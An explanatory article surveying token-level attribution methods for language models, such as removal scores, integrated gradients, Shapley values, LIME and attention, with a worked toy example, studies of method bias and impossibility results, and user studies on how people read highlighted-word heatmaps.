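# Do highlighted-word explanations give users a correct understanding of language models?

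## What does a highlighted word claim about a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a prediction, which may be a label ("positive review") or the next word of a reply. It computes the prediction through millions or billions of arithmetic operations, and nobody can see from these operations alone why it made one prediction rather than another. Token-level feature attribution methods are methods for explaining a single prediction. They give each word or piece of a word in the input a number for how much it influenced the output, and software usually shows these numbers as colours behind the text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count feature attribution among the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

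Highlighting methods produce similar-looking displays but calculate their word scores in different ways, so the correct reading of a coloured or uncoloured word depends on the method.

### Tokens, scores and heatmaps

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a description of the open-source attribution library Captum, gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "_sp" and "ending". A display that colours whole words therefore has to merge the scores of tokens that belong to the same word.

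An attribution method is a function that takes a model and a text and returns a number for each token. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) give this definition in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, with the convention that a high score implies high importance. They call it loose because it covers methods that measure quite different things. A heatmap shows the numbers as shades of colour, while a highlight only marks each word as important or not.

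Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an early example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their model sorts questions by the kind of answer wanted, and they coloured each word red if its score was positive, blue if negative and grey if zero. In "how many townships have a population above 50?", the words "how many" accounted for the prediction that the answer is a number, which is sensible. In another question, the name "charles" pushed the model towards "yes/no question". That is a shortcut, a cue that happens to predict the right answer in the data without being a good reason for it. Finding shortcuts is a large part of what people hope to get from heatmaps.

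A toy model with a two-word vocabulary makes it possible to check exactly what the colours mean. A positive output means the text is favourable, and a negative output means it is unfavourable. The model outputs 0 for the empty text, −1 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone, and +1 for "not bad". The output to explain is the +1.

Four numbers describe this model completely, but an attribution gives only two. The gap grows with the length of the text. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ versions, one for each choice of which tokens to keep, and the model may behave differently on each. For 20 tokens, that is over a million versions. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) puts 26 explanation methods into one notation and treats an attribution as a summary of all those outputs in n numbers. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they summarise the outputs.

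### How the methods compute a score

The most direct method removes one token and records how far the output falls:

score of token i = f(full text) − f(text without token i)

For "not" this gives 1 − (−2) = 3, and for "bad" 1 − (−1) = 2. The two scores add up to 5, although the model's output for "not bad" is only 1 higher than for the empty text. Deleting either word breaks up the same favourable combination, so each word gets full credit for it.

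With a real model, someone has to decide what removing a word means. A program can delete the token, replace it with a blank or substitute something else, and Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen conventions across images, tables and text. Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer". Changing "Palm" alone leaves a city name that would never normally appear with "FL", and the model's output on such a text may be erratic. They recommend a replacement that fits the context, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". The score then measures the effect of writing "Palm Coast" rather than "Seattle", which is a narrower claim than that "Palm Coast" mattered.

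Gradient methods replace deletion with a tiny nudge. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change:

score of token i = ∂f/∂xᵢ, where xᵢ is the embedding of token i

An embedding has many numbers, and so does its gradient, so they must be reduced to one score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the gradient vector, which measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size to the embedding can have. A length is never negative, so the score does not show whether a token raised or lowered the quantity being explained. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding and keeps the sign.

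The toy model's four outputs do not determine its gradients, which depend on what happens between "absent" and "present". Let a and b measure how far "not" and "bad" are present, from 0 to 1, and suppose the output is f = −a − 2b + 4ab, which gives all four known values. The gradient is −1 + 4b for "not" and −2 + 4a for "bad". At the full text, where a = b = 1, the gradients are 3 and 2, the same as the removal scores. They match only because this formula's output changes at a constant rate as one word's value changes and the other's stays fixed. Real models are not linear in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is not 0.

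Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a whole route instead of at its end:

score of token i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input and x′ is a baseline, an input meant to carry no information. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input to the model changes in a straight line from x′ to x. The formula averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the difference between x and x′. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at about 20 to 300 points on the line. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, because each score is a share of f(x) − f(x′).

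On the toy model, with the empty text as the starting point, the gradient for "not" runs from −1 to 3 and averages 1, so "not" gets a score of 1. The gradient for "bad" runs from −2 to 2 and averages 0, so "bad" gets 0. The scores add up to 1, as they should.

These scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is "not" alone, the only change is the addition of "bad", which moves the output from −1 to +1, so "bad" gets 2 and "not" gets 0. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar two-variable example and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, although it corresponds to no possible text. They justify this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a word with no importance.

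Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to text, the method builds the input up one token at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output at the moment token i arrives:

score of token i = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other tokens, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. "Not bad" has two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the output by −1 and "bad" then adds 2. If "bad" comes first, it changes the output by −2 and "not" then adds 3. The averages are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Computing exact values requires running the model on all 2ⁿ cut-down texts, so programs sample a limited number of orders.

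Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two inputs. The researchers call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

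LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. It runs the complicated model on many copies of the text with tokens missing, and looks for the numbers b that make

Σ over S of π(S) × [f(S) − b₀ − (sum of bᵢ for the tokens in S)]²

as small as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps most of the b's at zero. The bᵢ are the scores. The weight π(S) sets how much each cut-down text counts, and Covert and colleagues proved that, without the penalty, this choice can turn LIME into several of the other methods. Counting only the full text and the texts with one token missing reproduces the removal scores, 3 and 2. Counting every version equally gives what game theorists call Banzhaf values, which for "not bad" are 1 and 0. The equal-weight fit is poor, incidentally. It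 misses each of the toy model's four outputs by exactly 1, because no sum of separate word effects can reproduce a model in which two unfavourable words make a favourable phrase.

Attention weights are the odd ones out, since they are quantities the model computes anyway. Most current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, at each position in the text, the model mixes in information from other tokens in proportions that add up to 1, and those proportions are the attention weights. A layer has several such mixers, or heads, and a simple score averages over all of them:

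score of token i = average over layers and heads of (attention weight on token i)

Attention scores cannot be calculated from the toy model's outputs. One model could put weights of 0.9 on "not" and 0.1 on "bad", while another with the same four outputs could do the reverse. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that raised the output from one that lowered it. Liu and colleagues note that attention-based scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

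"Bad" therefore scores 2 by removal and 0 by Shapley values, and both scores are correct. The removal score is the effect of deleting "bad" from this text. The Shapley value averages the word's effect when it stands alone, which is −2, and its effect beside "not", which is +2. A heatmap of the Shapley values would leave "bad" uncoloured, and a reader could easily conclude that the word did not matter, even though deleting it would flip the output from +1 to −1.

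A token can score 0 and still affect the model's output, as "bad" shows. Removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all obey the dummy axiom, which guarantees only that a token with no effect in any context scores 0. Removal can also miss words that matter when they overlap. If either of two words of praise in a review is enough for a favourable verdict, deleting just one changes nothing, so both score 0. Scores for pairs of words can reveal such combinations, but they have drawbacks that a later section discusses. Sarpong and Commey claim that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report those assumptions along with the heatmap.

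### When the output is generated text

The toy model returns a single number, but a chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, predicting each one from the prompt and everything written so far. Each output token therefore has its own set of scores. Captum can display these scores as a grid of coloured cells, with the prompt along the top and the output down the side.

Most people want one heatmap of the prompt, which requires combining the rows. For a given response, Captum by default scores the log probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies removal to the whole response, comparing its probability with and without the information in one prompt token.

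Summing scores across the words of a reply can hide large effects, as averaging did with "not bad". Miglani and colleagues continued the prompt about Dave with "His personal interests include" and computed Shapley values for the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These sum to about −0.07, so a heatmap of the summed scores would leave "Palm Coast" almost blank, though it had the largest effect of any part of the prompt on both golf and hiking.

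Highlighting can also lose information when a model works through a problem in steps. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) describe the usual procedure, which scores each output token against everything before it, discards the scores that fall on the model's own earlier output, and sums the rest. Suppose a final answer draws 80% of its score from an intermediate result and 20% from prompt word B, and the intermediate result depended entirely on prompt word A. The usual procedure, applied to the answer, shows only B. Walker and Ewetz instead pass the intermediate result's share back to the prompt words it depended on, so A receives 80% and B keeps 20%. When they deleted prompt sentences in order of score on arithmetic word problems, their method beat plain summing in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. One drawback is that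 it sets negative scores to zero before passing anything back.

Whether the model's own words should receive scores depends on the question. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". One can ask what made "noir" likely as the next token, and the answer is largely the preceding words, "Le chien est". One can also ask which word of the prompt accounts for "noir". That word is "black", and a method finds it only by holding the French words fixed and scoring the English ones. A third question is how the prompt affected the whole French sentence. All three questions are legitimate, and each has its own heatmap.

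Nguyen applied integrated gradients to an open model that answered 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own words received 29% of the total and the user's question 25%. The rest went to a system prompt and formatting tokens. A reader who took these scores as a measure of the prompt's influence would badly underestimate the effect of the question, an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed, on average only about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

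Even for a single output token, researchers must choose which quantity to explain. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Nguyen found that attributing the logit and attributing the logarithm of the probability produced rankings of the prompt tokens that correlated at only 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order. Liu and colleagues offer separate scores for one target word, for the model's whole range of likely next words, and for its confidence. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and colleagues (2026) argue more fundamentally that most existing techniques originated with models that encode a text rather than continue it, and that their straight-line approximations are poorly suited to generated text.

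### From a correct score to a true belief

Researchers judge explanations by several standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. A heatmap of "not bad" with "bad" in deep blue, for negative, would look plausible to anyone who knows English, but it would be wrong as an account of what deleting "bad" would do to this output.

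A common test of faithfulness masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the output changes, as in *DePass* (2025). On "not bad", such a test could not distinguish the removal scores from the Shapley values. Both rank "not" above "bad", so the tester would mask "not" first either way and measure the same fall of 3. The two heatmaps would still give a reader different impressions of "bad".

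Simulatability is how well people who have seen explanations can predict the model's outputs, compared with people who have not. It tests the reader's mental model, or working picture of how the language model behaves and why.

A heatmap gives its reader a true belief about a model only if three conditions hold. The scores must accurately reflect the model. The reader must perceive the scores as shown, without being swayed by a word's length or a prior opinion about it. And the reader must draw the right conclusion about other inputs, since a belief about what drives a model is a belief about what it would do if the text were different. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the next. Schuff and colleagues note that people may misunderstand even an entirely faithful attribution.

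The toy model isolates the step from scores to other inputs by assuming that the scores are correct and that the reader perceives them perfectly. Schuff and colleagues observe that people often read scores causally, expecting that changing a high-scoring token will alter the model's behaviour more than changing a low-scoring one. A natural way to quantify this is to start from the +1 and subtract the score of each removed token.

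| Text | Actual output | Prediction from removal scores (3, 2) | Prediction from Shapley values (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| (empty) | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Removal scores let this reader predict the output well when one word is removed, but badly when both are. Shapley values have the opposite problem, and even lead the reader to expect "not" by itself to be favourable. A reader who knew which method had produced the colours could avoid the worst of these errors, but the colours don't show the method, and even a reader who knew it couldn't recover four outputs from two scores. When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they acknowledged that their work addressed the relative importance of input features but left open how the features interact and what logic the network applies to them.

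## Are the scores themselves right?

Attribution scores are hard to check because people want them when they do not know what a model relied on. Researchers therefore build test cases in which they do know, and the scores often do poorly.

### Preferences that come from the method

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on texts of 20 randomly chosen tokens, such as full stops and commas, and gave each text a random label. There was nothing to learn, so after training on 8,000 texts the models performed at chance level. The researchers then ran six attribution methods on 1,000 new texts and recorded which token in each text got the highest score. Since neither a token's position nor its identity carried any information about the label, the top score should have fallen equally often on every position and every kind of token.

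It did not. The table averages their published results over three kinds of random text and two small language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT. They trained each model ten times. A value of 0 means the top scores were spread evenly, and 1 means they were spread as unevenly as possible.

| Method | Preference for certain positions | Preference for certain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.22 |
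| Gradient × input | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Partition SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.09 |

When ModernBERT was given texts made of full stops and commas, the top score from the plain gradient was mostly at the very start of the text. The top scores from integrated gradients were spread more evenly over positions but fell more often on full stops than on commas. On BERT, any position preference was mostly for the end of the text.

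Part of the pattern may reflect what the models really do, since a model trained on random labels may come to depend on something arbitrary, such as the first token. But the methods also differed from one another on the same trained models, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some methods add a bias of their own. In all six combinations of model and data, the method whose preferred positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the furthest from an even spread. Someone who runs several methods therefore has some reason to distrust the one that differs most from the rest.

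The bias was weaker in a second experiment, where the models learned, almost perfectly, to recognise texts about cause and effect. Each test text contained three sentences, and the researchers presented every set of three in all six orders, so that the strongest cue came first, second and third equally often. BERT's top-scoring tokens still fell slightly too often in the last sentence. For ModernBERT on texts that did describe causes, the bias was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with Partition SHAP. LIME on BERT mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while integrated gradients on ModernBERT picked a mix of causal verbs, punctuation, articles and topic words like "climate".

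A brightly coloured first word may reflect the model, the method or both, and a reader can't tell which from the display. The usual checks may not help either. On random texts made of punctuation marks, the researchers tried deleting the highest-scoring token and, separately, keeping only that token. The predictions hardly changed for any of the six methods, so neither test singled out the plain gradient, which was the most biased.

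### Highlights checked against known answers

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested highlights by giving models false information, which shows whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. Asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, a model answers "Newport" from memory. The researchers then add a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and the highlights should fall on it. If it still answers "Newport", it relied on memory. In other cases, they added an irrelevant passage or two passages with different answers. With two passages, the model's answer showed which one it had used.

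They tested four methods on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three were familiar: removal, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer. They developed the fourth, MechLight, which searches the whole model for the attention head that most raises the given answer above its rival and displays that head's attention weights as highlights.

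When the model was given a single false passage, the five highest removal scores typically eliminated about 20% of the uncertainty about whether its answer came from the passage or from memory, though this varied a lot between models and datasets. The five highest MechLight scores eliminated 16.5%, and those from integrated gradients and attention about 9%. When the model had two passages to choose from, MechLight eliminated 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one it had used, and removal 17.9%. MechLight was the best method overall, but it has a built-in advantage in distinguishing the passage from memory, because it looks for a head that promotes the passage's answer when the model gave that answer, and for one that promotes the remembered answer otherwise.

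Integrated gradients did much better at locating the answer word itself. When a model had copied its answer from a single false passage, the answer word typically ranked about third in the passage, almost as high as with MechLight. Removal usually placed it lower, and attention did worst. But the scores that integrated gradients gave to the passage differed little whether or not the model had used it, so a reader who sees "Ankara" in a strong colour may be wrong to conclude that the model took its answer from the passage.

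All four methods got worse as passages got longer, and all showed a position bias when there were two passages. On long texts, removal and integrated gradients tended to score the later passage higher, and the two attention-based methods the earlier one, even after the passages were swapped. Sun and colleagues cannot tell how much of this bias comes from the models and how much from the methods. They also read 200 failures, in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. The top scores often went to words like "The" in short passages, to names and descriptions near the answer in long ones, and to question words such as "Who" in both.

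### What Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot reveal

Better software might fix some of these failures, but not all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some questions about a model, Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing, even when computed exactly.

Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. If the baseline consists of several inputs, completeness uses the model's average output over them. Linearity applies to models that add up a separate contribution from each input feature. It requires each feature to get the score it would get if its contribution were the whole model.

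The theorem requires that the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval the user is asking about. It also requires that the set of models be rich enough to include models that behave in any given way inside that interval and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last requirement.

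The proof rests on a simple observation, which a model with one feature is enough to show. Suppose the feature's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. By completeness, the score must be f(1) − f(0). Here are three models made of straight lines between the points shown:

| Model near 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
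| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three get a score of 1. Whatever a model does near the input, changing its behavior farther away can give the score any desired value. Linearity extends this to many features, because one can build a model as a sum of such functions and adjust each separately.

Suppose a user has a rule for judging from the score whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased. The rising and falling models have the same score, so the rule must treat them alike. If it gives the answer "rising" with probability p, it is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. The rule's worst success rate on rising models and its worst success rate on falling models therefore add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

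The same argument applies when someone looking for a shortcut wants to know whether the output depends on the feature at all in that neighbourhood. A positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well a treatment worked.

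The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, but not how small those changes must be.

This theorem may not fully carry over to text. It assumes features that vary continuously, and although the researchers expect it to hold for features with more than a few separate values, a token that is either present or deleted has only two. Shapley values still have a similar problem in that case, because they give "bad" in "not bad" a score of 0, the same score they would give a word that never matters.

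A more serious objection is that the theorem guarantees only that misleading models exist, and training might rarely produce them. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong about the direction of the output for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and used scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. They ran no experiments on text, so it is still unclear how often scores for language models are misleading in this way.

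Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that whether an explanation is informative depends on the model's complexity. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. For data in tables, they prove that Shapley values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative if the function's slope and curvature are known to be small. So the same scores can support a sound conclusion only if the reader knows that the model is simple or stable, which a heatmap alone doesn't show.

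### Sound answers to narrower questions

These problems don't make a score wrong as a measure of what it is defined to measure. A removal score, for instance, is by definition correct about the effect of deleting that one token. Removal scores don't have to add up to any particular total, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on the question first and then running the model on the changed inputs, which can take many runs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such sensitivities, with no false alarms.

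Some recent work on language models follows this approach. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs it takes to estimate the effects of all single deletions at once. Its guarantee holds if the model satisfies a stability condition. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, measure how much a model's answers change when a word is replaced by one of the words closest to it in meaning. Because chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, the researchers sample many answers to the original and altered prompts and check whether the two sets differ by more than answers to the original prompt differ among themselves. In one example, the answers to a request for legal advice were sensitive to the person's name, which should not have mattered. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but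 they illustrate it with examples rather than testing it against known answers.

However, readers may want to know something other than what the score measures. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a manual page that confirms the answer to a programming question. If the model had already learned that fact in training, deleting the page changes nothing, so the page's score is near zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. They compared how each method ranked passages before and after further training taught a model some of the relevant knowledge. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods they tested, where 1 means identical.

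Trinh and colleagues count this low score as unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer after the model has learned the same fact elsewhere. But the model now needs the passage less, so the score correctly reflects the effect of deleting it. The score is wrong only as a measure of support, and a user who reads it that way might discard the one passage that would let them verify the answer.

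### Predicting what removal does

Attention weights are not defined as measures of how removing a word would change a model's prediction, and in 2019 researchers argued over whether they explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often leave a prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding other possible weights does not show that the model's actual weights are uninformative, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one means by explanation.

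*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) made the dispute measurable by treating a token as influential if removing it makes the model's response less likely. Averaging attention over all heads can be quite inaccurate by this standard, because heads do different jobs. When a model answered a question about the length of a field goal in an American football report, one head attended mainly to the distances of the kicks, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The researchers deleted random parts of many texts, recorded the effects, and used them to learn how much weight to give each head. The resulting scores were about as good as those from methods that run many deletions for every new text, and took several times less computation.

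They use two tests. The first, a common one, deletes the highest-scoring parts of the text. The second deletes random sets of words or sentences and checks whether the summed scores correctly rank the effects of those deletions. The second test is closer to what a reader needs, since a reader may wonder about any word, not just the highest-scoring ones.

On the first kind of test, good methods clearly beat chance. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages that the model had to complete with one word, and blanked out the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the log probability of the right word fell by an average of 1.32 with their best scoring method, 1.19 with integrated gradients and 0.26 with randomly chosen tokens. This means the right word became about 3.7 times less likely with their best method and about 1.3 times less likely with random tokens.

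But the best method depends on the model and the task. On the same passages, integrated gradients produced a fall of only 0.69 for a small Gemma model, not far above the 0.42 from random deletion. For a larger Gemma model translating German, they beat every other method. Liu and colleagues' own scores did significantly better than the others in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Someone looking at a heatmap of a different model can't know how well the method works for that model without running the test.

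Comparisons between methods can also go wrong. Some tests blur each token by an amount that depends on its score, so two methods whose scores are distributed differently may remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes keeping the amount of remaining information the same for every method, so that no method does better merely by removing more.

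A good result on removal tests shows that the top-scoring tokens matter to the output, but not that a reader can use the scores to distinguish between two accounts of how the model reached it. Sun and colleagues were surprised to find that integrated gradients and attention did well on such tests even though they revealed so little about whether a model had used the passage it was given.

Gradients and attention weights require access to a model's internals, which users of closed commercial models don't have. One workaround is to compute the scores on an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests this on yes-or-no questions by deleting the same sentences or words from prompts to different models and comparing the effects. For every pair of models, the effects of deleting sentences agreed less than the predictions did. Average agreement between effects was 0.451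 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words. Two models can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, and a word-level heatmap from one is weak evidence of which words matter to the other.

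## Do readers take in the scores as they are shown?

People judge a word's importance in a heatmap mostly by its colour, but they also tend to rate a longer word as more important than a short word of the same shade, and the colours of neighbouring words can shift their judgement. The main evidence comes from five studies by overlapping teams: three by Schuff and colleagues, and two by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*.

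### How the rating studies worked

In the first study, 50 people each read 150 short English sentences from online reviews. They were recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The model's supposed task was to decide whether each sentence was positive or negative, and a deeper red behind a word meant that the word had influenced the model more. In each sentence, participants rated how important they thought one randomly chosen word was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). This produced 7,500 ratings.

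A program drew every word's score at random, with new scores for each participant, so the study involved no real model. Random scores let the researchers cover pale and dark shades equally without tying the results to one attribution method. They also produced heatmaps that made no sense, which was deliberate, because a real model's reasons may not make sense either. If a model relies on a full stop, for example, readers should be able to learn that from the heatmap.

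Random scores also separate the effect of word length from the effect of colour. A real model might give long words higher scores, and people could then rate those words higher because they are darker. With random scores, long words are on average no darker than short ones, so if people still rate them higher, the cause must be the way people read the display.

There is no correct rating for a given shade, since nothing makes a score of 0.5 worth a 4 rather than a 5. The researchers therefore asked whether words of the same colour got systematically different ratings. They fitted a statistical model, an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which in simplified form is

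hidden importance = curve(colour) + curve(word length) + curve(sentence length) + … + the reader's own tendency

Each curve takes whatever shape fits the ratings and is flat if the factor makes no difference. The last term accounts for people who give high ratings to everything. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the model divides the hidden scale into seven ranges, one for each rating. In the first study, for example, values between 3.29 and 5.15 correspond to a rating of 4.

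The second study repeated this with German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, and collected 3,750 ratings from 25 people. The third used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 new participants, split evenly between an ordinary heatmap and two alternative displays. Jacovi and colleagues used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a fact-checking task. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw Shapley values from a real model, computed with the SHAP package.

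### What changes a rating besides colour

The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings of an ordinary heatmap, after allowing for colour. A dash means the researchers reported no test.

| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
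| Order of presentation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank of the colour in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Positive or negative tone of the word | yes | – | no | – | – |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

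Colour had by far the strongest influence. In the first study its F statistic was 729, compared with 4.4 for rank, 4.2 for word length, 2.1 for order of presentation, 1.8 for sentence length and 1.6 for tone. An F statistic measures how clearly the data rule out a flat curve, which differs from the size of the effect, but the curve for colour also spanned a much wider range than the others. Most readers can evidently distinguish dark words from pale ones. The distortions are likely to matter when two words have similar scores, or when someone compares words from different texts.

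Colour may dominate less with real scores. In the SHAP study, the F statistic for colour was only 19, against 4.4 for word length. Unlike the random scores, the SHAP scores were not spread evenly over all shades, so readers in that study probably saw less variation in colour.

Word length was the only factor that distorted readers' ratings in all five studies. In the English reviews, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, which has longer words, they rose up to about 15 characters and then levelled off. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the coloured box behind the word, which grows with each letter. They largely don't explain the fall in English.

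People gave higher ratings as they worked through the 150 sentences, an order effect that levelled off about halfway in German but continued to the end in the English reviews. The researchers left out a practice round so that they could see such changes. They suspect that people start cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases, and they advise anyone who checks a model with heatmaps to look at enough of them.

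Rank matters because people compare colours within a sentence. A word's rating can fall when the other words get darker, even if its own colour stays the same. One participant saw four levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed the third darkest. Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings in two of the studies. Schuff and colleagues suggest that more words bring a wider range of colours, and that people hold back their top ratings when they don't know how dark the red can get. The same shade of red can therefore suggest different degrees of importance in different texts.

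Some participants also distinguished sharply between a very pale word and one that seemed to have no colour, although the two words' scores can be almost the same. This is a problem for anyone who needs to show small influences.

In the German study, one point on the rating scale corresponds to about 1.7 units on the hidden scale. By this conversion, a word entirely in capitals was rated about one point higher than a lower-case word of the same colour, though this estimate is imprecise. A word with an initial capital was rated about a quarter of a point higher, and numbers were rated about 0.8 points higher than punctuation marks. Jacovi and colleagues report reproducing the effect of capital letters with both random and SHAP scores, but their published statistics for SHAP show no significant effect (p = 0.71).

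All these curves are averages, and readers differed greatly. Some gave higher ratings overall, and a darker colour raised the rating much more for some readers than for others. Part of this may only reflect how people use a seven-point scale, but the same heatmap may still leave two people with quite different impressions of how much a word mattered.

### The reader's own opinion of the word

In the first study, participants rated slightly positive words lowest for a given colour, and gave higher ratings to words that were more strongly positive or negative. Strongly emotional words are the ones people would use to judge a review themselves. Schuff and colleagues think that participants partly replaced the hard question of which words mattered to the model with the easier question of which words would matter to them, which psychologists call attribute substitution.

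Some of the written comments fit this account. One participant gave the full stop in "Room was amazing ." a 3 although it was red, and could not see why a full stop would be important. Others rated by the colour, against their own opinion. One participant, who saw the single word "best" in a pale shade, wrote that the only word in a text ought to be important, but gave it a 2 because the colour was so light.

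The statistical evidence for this bias is weaker than for word length. Only two of the five studies report a test of tone, and in the one that used integrated gradients, the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). That result is hard to interpret because a real sentiment model presumably gives high scores to emotional words, so colour and tone are correlated.

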